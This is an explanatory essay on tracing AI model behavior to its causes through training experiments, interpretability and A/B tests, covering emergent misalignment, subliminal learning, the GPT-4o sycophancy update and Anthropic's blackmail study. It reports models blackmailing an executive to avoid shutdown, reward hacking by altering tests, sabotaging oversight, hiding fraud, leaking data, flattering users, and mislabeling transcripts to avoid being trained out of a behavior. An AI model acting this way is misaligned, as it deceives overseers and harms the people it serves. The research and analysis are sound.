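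Another remedy is to leave the bad month out of the "before" figure. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* describes a method that divides each camera site's history into four periods: before selection, selection, the wait for the camera, and after installation. Researchers then ignore the selection period. An AI company could similarly wait a month before fixing a fault and use that month as the baseline, but its users would have to put up with the fault in the meantime, which would be hard to defend if the fault were dangerous.

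The company can also use the older records it already has. If it received 110 reports of invented citations in the eleven months before March, the Bayesian estimate becomes $(20+110+22)/(2+12)$, or about 10.9 a month. If March was only bad luck, the company should then expect reports to fall by about half without any fix. If the model changed in March, the older records come from a different model and the company shouldn't rely on them.

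For test scores, the equivalent is to choose the best fix with one set of prompts and measure it with another. Any luck that helped the fix win on the first set won't carry over to the second. But if the team checks the second set after every attempt, it will soon be choosing fixes by their luck on that set too, and will need new prompts.

Finally, the team can write down its predictions before making the change. For invented citations, it might predict about 14 reports if the fix does nothing (likely range 6 to 22) and about 7 if the fix halves the problem (likely range 2 to 13). A count of 10 falls within both ranges, so it wouldn't show whether the fix worked. Without the written predictions, the team would probably see a fall from 22 to 10 and conclude that it had.

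One month's count for one category is too noisy to judge most fixes, but a company can learn more by pooling the results of many fixes. Suppose it records 25 fixes, each made just after a category's monthly count reached 22. If none of them worked, the following months should bring a total of about 350 reports, give or take about 40. If the fixes cut misbehavior by a fifth on average, the total should be about 280, which would be hard to explain by chance. That would be decent evidence that the company's fixes usually help, although it still couldn't tell which of the 25 had worked.

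## Training experiments that trace model behavior to its cause

An AI developer can come very close to observing the same model with and without a suspected cause, which a road engineer can't do with a road and a speed camera. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly, train one copy on a suspect dataset and another on a dataset that differs in one respect, and then ask both copies the same questions. The second copy provides the counterfactual that Zollo could never observe for his banks.

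Two copies of the same version can still differ by chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Researchers therefore train several copies of each version with different random seeds (the numbers that set those choices).

### One dataset in three versions

Betley and colleagues used this method to study emergent misalignment, the effect that surprised the researchers they surveyed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

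Fine-tuning on any code might have damaged the model, or the security holes themselves might have. The model might also have learned from the fact that the answers harmed people who had asked for ordinary code. Betley and colleagues made two more datasets to separate these explanations.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Broad misbehavior in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
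| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with security holes | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code (the same requests) | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose | The same code with security holes | No |

The secure dataset rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. The educational dataset has the same answers as the insecure one, so the security holes alone don't seem to be enough to cause the behavior. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention matters. A well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a teacher who asks for it, but would not secretly give it to someone who hadn't asked.

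Someone who used this model without knowing its history would have little reason to suspect that a set of programming exercises caused its behavior, because the exercises look nothing like the behavior. Once someone does suspect them, a developer can easily test the idea, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples costs very little compared with pre-training and the result is available soon afterwards.

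*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, repeated the comparison with advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each subject. Only training on the wrong answers caused broad misbehavior. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

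Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad advice. They are more likely to reward bad behavior by accident, such as when a model alters a test so that its faulty code passes, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could produce emergent misalignment when the reward favored wrong answers, even though a reward is only a single number. When they trained a model on real coding tasks that it could cheat on, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did find emergent misalignment in a reinforcement learning setting taken from production. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear why the misalignment was so much broader in one than in the other.

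### Testing causes inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, called features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave.

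Ten features had a strong effect. Strengthening the most powerful one, which the researchers called the toxic persona, made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. This is much better evidence of a cause than the rise in activity alone, which could be a by-product of the training.

In a follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened about 30 promising features in each of four openly available models. The features had descriptions such as sarcasm, manipulation and requests to ignore the rules. Only about a fifth of them caused misbehavior, so most would have been wrongly blamed without this test. The size of a feature's rise did not predict whether strengthening it would cause misbehavior.

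One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misbehavior in 62 percent of answers, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features picked at random from those that had risen did almost nothing. So developers now have some ability to find a cause of misbehavior inside a model and test it directly. But they can know that a villainous persona produces the bad answers without knowing which training data strengthened it.

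### A fix that passes the usual test

Wang and colleagues reported that 200 examples of good behavior were enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) checked fixes of this sort by asking the standard questions both in their usual form and in a form that resembled the bad training data, for instance by requiring the answer to be formatted as Python code.

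In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary, harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, the model misbehaved in less than 0.4 percent of its answers to the standard questions, but in 22 percent when it had to use the Python format. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never misbehaved when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it did so 9 percent of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

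A developer who diluted the bad data and reran the standard questions would think the problem was solved. This is another case of outcome ambiguity. A carefully controlled experiment doesn't prevent it, because both copies of the model can answer perfectly if the questions don't test for the problem.

The original educational dataset had the same flaw. When Dubiński and colleagues phrased the questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on that dataset misbehaved 7.1 percent of the time, while models trained on secure code hardly ever did. At least in that model, a legitimate request therefore seems to confine the damage to similar situations without fully preventing it. Betley was on both teams, and the correction took about a year. The team could make it by training new models on the old data and asking them different questions, but a bank has no way to repeat a merger from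 1988.

One of the more effective fixes was to train GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code. It then misbehaved 0.4 percent of the time in the Python format. By the paper's rounded figures, that is about four times the rate on the standard questions without the format, but still a large improvement.

In the same study, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed. The training data was meant to give them Hitler's personality, with an added instruction that should have kept it in check. Under one harmless-looking system prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time. Training one copy of each version is therefore not enough, because a team that tested a single model could have concluded either that the prompt brings out the personality or that it doesn't.

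### A cause that nobody can read in the data

An expert could see that something was wrong with the insecure code dataset by reading it, but couldn't do the same with the data that produces subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a bias, perhaps by instructing it to love cats in a system prompt. They then ask it to continue sequences of numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the results. The student becomes more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, even though its fine-tuning data contains only numbers.

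Cloud and colleagues removed explicit references to the animal from the data, and the preference still came through. Their theory explains this for a student and teacher that start from the same weights. In a simplified version, suppose the teacher's bias has moved its weights from that starting point by a small amount $d$. Its answers about numbers then change by roughly $Jd$, where $J$ describes how those answers respond to each weight. A student that takes one small training step to match the answers changes its own weights by

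$$s=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step (this assumes that training minimizes the squared difference between the answers). The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$d\cdot s=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2$$

which can't be negative. So unless the bias has no effect at all on the teacher's numbers, imitating them pulls the student toward the teacher's weights, and the love of cats is partly stored in those weights.

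Researchers disagree about how much the shared starting point matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), published two months later, varied the starting weights, pre-training data, model size and architecture, and found that student and teacher didn't have to share any of these for the effect to occur. Both may be partly right, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that the effect is most consistent between versions of the same model. But a developer who decided in August to train only on data from unrelated models would have had reason to doubt that rule by October.

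*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student model may acquire a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same one. An investigator who tries to explain a model's odd preference by looking for a teacher that shares it could therefore rule out the teacher that caused it.

Comparing copies of the model trained on different data can identify the cause here, even though reading the data more carefully won't. Suppose one copy trains on numbers from a biased teacher, and another trains on numbers from the same teacher without the bias. If only the first copy starts to prefer cats, the numbers caused the preference. But someone has to suspect the numbers before running this comparison, and a company might have hundreds of datasets that look more suspicious.

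### From behavior back to training data

Ideally, a developer could start from a bad answer and get a list of the training examples responsible. There is an obvious definition of responsibility for this purpose:

$$\text{effect of example } z = B(D)-B(D\setminus z)$$

Here $B(D)$ is how often a model trained on dataset $D$ misbehaves, and $D\setminus z$ is the same dataset without example $z$. Measuring each example's effect exactly would take a new training run for every example, and the results can still be misleading. If either of two documents is enough to cause the same misbehavior, removing only one changes nothing, so each appears harmless.

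Practical methods rely on evidence that takes less compute to gather. Vetter and colleagues started with 23 features that caused misbehavior when strengthened, and ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated them. The top pages often described villains, domination and control, and many came from blogs and from fan sites about fictional characters. Such pages are a plausible source of the models' misbehavior, but the ranking alone doesn't show that they caused it.

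Vetter and colleagues then tested whether text like this could cause emergent misalignment by itself. They fine-tuned three models on the pages, cleaned up and arranged as answers to questions. The highest rate of misbehavior was 4.6 percent, and in that case almost a third of the answers were incoherent. But when they had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, Gemma 3's rate reached 10.4 percent and its answers stayed mostly coherent. When the inspiration was random pages instead, the rate reached 4 percent. The dark content mattered, but so did its form, though they couldn't tell whether the important part was the question-and-answer format or something about the way models write.

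The paper also acknowledges that its web pages came from a public collection that is probably similar to the four models' pre-training data, which their makers haven't published. It acknowledges too that a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Adding or removing such pages during pre-training would test this directly, but that was too expensive for the study.

Another approach is to examine how fine-tuning changed the weights. A developer who saved the model before and after a round of fine-tuning can subtract one set of weights from the other to isolate that round's effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses this difference, without the training data, to identify traits that a student model acquired subliminally. It also cites a method by Goel and colleagues that trains a separate model to describe such differences in words. With these methods,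 a developer could learn what a round of training had taught the model, which would considerably narrow the search for a behavior's cause, but not which examples were responsible. Finding a trait that researchers have planted is also easier than finding one nobody knows about.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic's investigation of a well-known failure shows what these methods can reveal about a commercial model. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 read emails at a fictional firm called Summit Bridge showing that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him in up to 96 percent of runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the designers made blackmail tempting in the scenario, and Anthropic hasn't seen it happen in actual use.

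Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's technical account, started with three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude well behaved was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
2. Other training, such as practice at coding, had side effects on its behavior.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pre-training.

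They concluded that the third was "largely responsible". Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the blackmail test the model worked alone and used tools such as email.

Several findings support this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good behavior to the Claude character in particular. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, the model misbehaved less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. When they ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model, its misbehavior fell slightly. It should have risen if the rewards had been encouraging blackmail.

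That last experiment is the most direct evidence against the first hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about the second, because the reinforcement learning concentrated on tasks designed to make the model harmless, so a side effect of training on coding tasks might not have shown up.

The Next Web reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson as often as Claude did, and that GPT-4.1 did so 80 percent of the time. A fault peculiar to Anthropic's rewards wouldn't explain why other companies' models did this. The cause could be internet text, which all these models learned from, or a weakness in training methods that the companies share.

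### Good conduct, good reasons and unlike data

Kutasov and colleagues then compared remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehavior on three honeypots, tests that give a model an opportunity to do something wrong. The three tests involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
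| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens (about 10,000 transcripts) | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because the rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every transcript showed an assistant behaving well in a situation very like the test. The rate fell much further when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its reasons. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

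The advice data worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, even though the AI only advised a user facing a dilemma instead of facing one itself, as it did in the test. To find out what made the data effective, the team removed individual steps from the process that produced it. Without the step in which Claude improved the questions, misbehavior was 2 percent, which could be chance. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior was 19 percent.

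This ablation shows that the rewriting mattered. It is weaker evidence that the reasons mattered, because Claude's rewritten answers may also be clearer, more careful or more consistent. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

The most useful result for other developers is that training on data resembling the test lowered the measured rate of misbehavior but didn't improve the model's results on a separate, broader set of automated checks. Such training can therefore leave a company with a test that no longer detects the problem, while the model is about as likely to misbehave elsewhere as it was before.

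The commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both trained on scenarios like the test, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the new methods.

Palat's news article, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, misses this distinction. It credits Haiku 4.5's perfect score to the improved training, including the explanations and the advice. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic applied those methods to its products only from Opus 4.5 onward, so Haiku 4.5's score probably came more from training on similar scenarios. The mistake is easy to make when a company describes its old and new remedies together and models score perfectly under both.

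### Whether the cure reveals the cause

Training Claude on stories about good AIs reduced blackmail, but this does not show that stories about bad AIs had caused it. If a faulty reward had taught Claude to blackmail people, the stories about good AIs might still have made it stop.

The Bayesian rule from the support team's example applies here too. Suppose, for illustration, that the stories had a 90 percent chance of helping if the fault came from pre-training and a 60 percent chance if it came from a faulty reward. Their success would then favor pre-training by only 3 to 2. It would be strong evidence only if the stories were very unlikely to fix a fault that came from somewhere else. The reinforcement learning experiment is better evidence because the two explanations predicted different results.

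Even if the fault came from pre-training, the model might have learned it from writing about people rather than from stories about evil AIs. The internet is full of thrillers, crime reports and office gossip in which people threaten each other to keep their jobs. A model that had never read about a malicious AI might still have learned from these how a cornered character behaves. The stories used as a remedy don't show which source was responsible, because their characters were both AIs and well behaved. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what such stories need to contain.

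Text about villains didn't reliably produce misbehavior in Vetter and colleagues' models, which is a further reason for caution. The comparison is loose, since they added the text by fine-tuning and used much less of it than pre-training would.

The technical account reflects some of this uncertainty. It presents the idea that models fall back on pre-training as a hypothesis, and says Claude "most likely learned" what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reduces the three hypotheses to two: a misaligned reward and a fault in the pre-trained model. In a post on X that Palat quotes, the company said it believed that the "original source" was online writing about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves. A headline in The Next Web stated as fact that Claude had "learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI".

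Each version is slightly more definite than the one before it, although nobody had done another experiment in between. But even Anthropic's post on X says "we believe", and The Next Web doubts whether the explanation is complete. Other developers should filter fiction out of their pre-training data if evil AIs in fiction are the cause, but if the cause is a gap in safety training, they should fill that gap, and filtering might achieve very little.

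### The failures that remained

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models from six companies. They tried many fictional scenarios and found four kinds of misconduct. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Several models altered records to hide a founder's fraud, including DeepSeek V4 in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Opus 4.5, which no longer blackmailed anyone, helped a nervous employee leak confidential test results after its own attempts to contact outsiders failed.

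These counts can't show whether Claude behaves better or worse than it did in 2025, because the scenarios are new. They also can't be used to rank the companies, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted each scenario until particular models misbehaved. Another model may have behaved well only because nobody had adjusted a scenario for it. And a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16 percent.

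The fourth kind of misconduct, mislabeling transcripts, is the most relevant to learning from failure. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train models out of such behavior, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time. It was wrong 3 percent of the time when told that the "compliant" transcripts would be used this way instead.

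Since nothing else in the request had changed, that one statement caused the difference. A cause in the prompt is far easier to establish than a cause in training, because the test takes minutes and doesn't require training a new model. The result also raises a problem for the other experiments, nearly all of which used AI judges to decide how often a model had misbehaved. A judge biased in favor of the behavior could wrongly report that a fix had worked. Stricter instructions reduced these errors considerably, and judges from other companies made far fewer of them. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of, so other judges may have biases that this test didn't cover.

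### What retraining can't settle

The experiments that best isolated a cause used fine-tuning, which takes relatively little compute. To find a cause in pre-training the same way, a developer would have to repeat the stage of training that uses the most compute. With ten possible causes, removing each in turn would take eleven runs including the original, and testing every combination would take 1,024. Results also vary between random seeds, so each run would have to be repeated, and no company is likely to do this much training to explain one unwanted behavior.

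Companies therefore test their suspicions on smaller or older models and assume that the results carry over, but sometimes they don't. After training on the educational dataset, GPT-4.1 misbehaved 7.1 percent of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3 percent of the time under the same prompt. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

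Anthropic saw improvements when it used the methods in its larger products, but it had also changed other training data, tasks and rewards in the meantime. This before-and-after comparison has several confounders, much like the one the support team made, whereas the experiments on Sonnet 4 changed one thing at a time.

Test recognition may be another confounder. If training teaches a model to recognize tests, its score can improve without any change in its behavior elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal features that represent awareness of being tested. Suppressing features can have side effects, so the loss of test awareness may not explain the whole increase. The higher rate is still more worrying, and Anthropic could find it only because it had access to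 the model's internals.

Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the main models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so their pre-training data couldn't have included it. Later models may well have been trained on many accounts of the test's Kyle Johnson scenario. To find out whether those models would still blackmail someone, a developer has to write new scenarios and keep them private, but then can't compare the results directly with the 96 percent blackmail rate from 2025.

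## A/B tests and staged rollouts of AI models

The commercial versions of Claude differed in many ways and came out months apart. An A/B test removes at least the difference in timing, because users get the old or the new version at random over the same period. Unlike tests on invented prompts, it also shows how a change affects the people who use the product.

### Why chance makes the comparison fair

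Suppose an AI company releases a new model and complaints fall by a fifth that week. The new model may be better, but a school holiday may also have started, or the previous week may have been unusually bad. If the company had given the new model to a random half of its users, both halves would have had the same holiday, and regression to the mean would have affected them equally. Each half would also contain about the same share of lawyers, beginners and frequent complainers, even if no one had thought of these differences in advance.

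Let $Y(1)$ be the number of complaints a user would make with the new version and $Y(0)$ the number with the old one. Nobody can observe both for the same user. The difference between the two groups' averages is

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid\text{new}]}_{\text{effect of the new version}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid\text{new}]-E[Y(0)\mid\text{old}]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

where "new" and "old" refer to the users who got each version. Random assignment makes the second part zero on average, and in large groups it will be close to zero. The group with the old version then provides the missing counterfactual.

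When users sort themselves into groups, existing differences between the groups can outweigh the effect being measured. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who see more crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more crashes and are also more attached to the product. An analyst who treated this correlation as causal would wrongly conclude that crashes reduce cancellations.

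The results of A/B tests also suggest how often companies draw false lessons without them. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved what they were meant to improve. Without a test, the people who thought the others worth building could easily have credited them with any improvement that followed. People also undervalue good ideas. A change to the headlines of advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, went untested for more than six months because nobody thought it important. When a developer tested it, revenue rose by 12 percent.

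### What a staged rollout can show

A company that uses a staged rollout might give a new model to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone. If serious problems show up at the first stage, the company can stop before the other 99 percent use the model. At a large company, 1 percent is still a lot of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 1 percent would have been 5 million.

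A staged rollout can limit the damage from a faulty model without random assignment, but finding the cause of a problem usually requires it. If the first 1 percent of users are the company's own staff or people in one country, they may differ from everyone else. If the company compares their complaints with last week's, it is again making a before-and-after comparison. A rollout becomes an A/B test only when the company picks the early users at random and compares them with others who still have the old version.

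Large technology companies often combine A/B tests with staged rollouts. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes software that gives a change to a small share of users and compares them with a control group as often as every 15 minutes. The software withdraws the change if an important measure gets much worse, and otherwise widens the test after several hours. These early checks can catch only large faults, and a final estimate of the change's effect normally takes one to two weeks.

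The software also has to measure the right thing. A website outage shows up within minutes, but a model can give slightly worse legal advice without breaking anything, and the people who receive the advice may be pleased with it. Anthropic's small "canary" releases, for instance, missed bugs in the systems that ran its models.

### Lessons from search engines

A bug in one Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting up the monthly number of queries:

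$$\text{queries}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

In an A/B test, the experimenter sets the number of users in each group, so the test can't show whether a change attracts new users. Queries per session can rise because the search engine is bad. "Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments: Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained" therefore recommends paying most attention to sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often. This is sensible for a search engine, although people might also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

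Experimenters can also misread how an effect changes over time. Users may click on a new feature out of curiosity, a novelty effect that soon fades, or they may need a while to get used to a change before they prefer it. But many apparent trends are noise. In a three-week test of a change with no effect, the first day's result has a 67 percent chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95 percent of final results. As more data arrive, the running average drifts back toward zero. If the early result was negative, the people who built the feature may think that users are starting to like it. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect became significant in the opposite direction as users adjusted.

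An A/B test assumes that people in one group don't affect those in the other. Chatbot users often affect each other, for example when someone with the new version posts a screenshot or a prompt that someone with the old version copies. If such contact makes the two groups behave more alike, the test will underestimate the new version's effect.

The randomization in an A/B test can fail. Upworthy, a website known for testing its headlines, left an archive of 32,487 experiments. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, warned that a fault in how the site stored pages may have affected 7,004 of them, or 22 percent. Companies can look for such faults with an A/A test, which gives both groups the same version. They also need to reshuffle users between experiments, because earlier treatment can have lasting effects. One Bing bug was so unpleasant that affected users hadn't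 fully returned to their old habits three months later.

### Counting rare harms

A few thousand users may be enough to find out whether people like a new model. A rare harm takes far more. If $p_1$ is the rate of harmful conversations with the old version and $p_2$ the rate with the new one, the number of conversations needed with each is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

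The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, meaning a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Harm rate, old version | Harm rate, new version | Conversations per version | Expected harmful conversations, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
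| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 23.5 million | 24 and 47 |

Detecting a doubling in the rate of a harm takes about 70 harmful conversations across both versions, however rare the harm is, so rarer harms require more conversations overall. With 10,000 conversations per version, a harm that had doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would appear no more common in the new version than in the old about 39 percent of the time.

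A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some worrying conversations. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. But that figure describes users' apparent condition, not how often the chatbot made anyone worse.

ChatGPT has enough traffic for any of the tests in the table, but the tests also require identifying the harmful conversations. Suppose a program catches all of them but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. At the original rate of harm, 1 in 10,000, it would produce about ten false alarms for every true one. Detecting a doubling of that rate would then take about 1.8 million conversations per version, nearly eight times as many as without false alarms. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but one person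 in a crisis may have fifty similar ones, so a careful company would count affected users instead.

### Why bundles are hard to test

The number of possible combinations doubles with every added change, so $k$ changes have $2^k$ combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

A search engine can cope with this because its software can switch each change on or off for each user. If ten changes each go to a separately chosen random half of users, the people with the first change and those without it will have about the same mixture of the other nine. The effect of each change can therefore be estimated from the same users. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that Bing was already running more than 200 experiments at the same time by 2013.

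The estimates can still miss changes that are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, two experiments on a shopping page each add a line of text. Either line is fine alone, but together they push the "buy" button off the bottom of the screen. In their 2020 overview, Kohavi and colleagues describe nightly tests that check every pair of experiments for such interactions, which means 19,900 pairs for 200 experiments. They report that unexpected interactions are rare.

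AI developers can't rely on either method for changes made in training. They can't switch off one part of a model's training for half the users, so each combination of changes needs its own trained model. Interactions between changes may also be more common, because each added reward signal dilutes the others.

Suppose a developer's reward signals have a total weight of 10, of which 6 belongs to a signal that discourages flattery. The developer is considering adding three new signals with a weight of 2 each. Suppose also that the model starts to flatter people once the anti-flattery signal falls below 40 percent of the total weight.

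| New signals added | Share of the protective signal | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | No |
| Any one | 50% | No |
| Any two | 43% | No |
| All three | 37.5% | Yes |

Suppose three new signals each pass their own test, and so does every pair, but the model becomes flattering when the developer releases all three. Removing any one signal will cure the flattery, so a team will blame whichever signal it removes. The team will have run a proper experiment and will be right that the flattery depended on that signal, but wrong to think it was the sole cause.

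### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs what happened from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a version that employees called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

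According to OpenAI's report of 2 May, the update's changes included ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

The evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the model. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and the safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good scores, and it chose to release the model.

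Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says in its report that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during internal hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the reporters are right, people at OpenAI had noticed the flattery, and the main problem was the company's decision to give the test results more weight.

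The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The staged rollout did little to limit the damage because it reached everyone before OpenAI understood the complaints.

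Developers can go back to an earlier version without knowing what went wrong, which makes this a good emergency measure, but it also restores the old version's faults. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included among the updates he called too sycophantic. An A/B test can also leave old faults in place, because it measures only the difference between two versions. If the old version already flatters people, a new one that flatters them just as much will pass.

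### What the A/B test got right

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the A/B test correctly showed that users liked HH. Because users were randomly assigned, the new model was likely the reason for the better results, though HH's lead was probably somewhat inflated, since it was the best of several candidates. OpenAI's mistake was to treat being liked as being good for users. Random assignment removes much of the causal ambiguity but not the outcome ambiguity, because it doesn't show whether a rise in daily visits is a success.

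OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as measures in its A/B tests. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, so good ratings were a poor check on the new reward signal. How often users returned didn't solve this problem. More frequent visits to a search engine probably mean that it is useful, but people could return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

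It is unclear why a model that did well in the test was so unpopular in public. The people who complained online may not have been typical, or a good average may have hidden a minority who hated it. Flattery may also work better in private. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may be pleased until they see screenshots of ChatGPT praising other people's too. In a small test, few users would have had friends with the same version. Ratings from the days when everyone had HH could help separate these explanations, but OpenAI's report doesn't include them.

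OpenAI's account of the cause is also provisional. In its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its report of 2 May, which calls the explanation an "early assessment", says several changes may each have contributed and together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The report adds that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but that OpenAI had no evidence that they did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examining HH found a single cause, which was giving too much weight to conversations that users liked.

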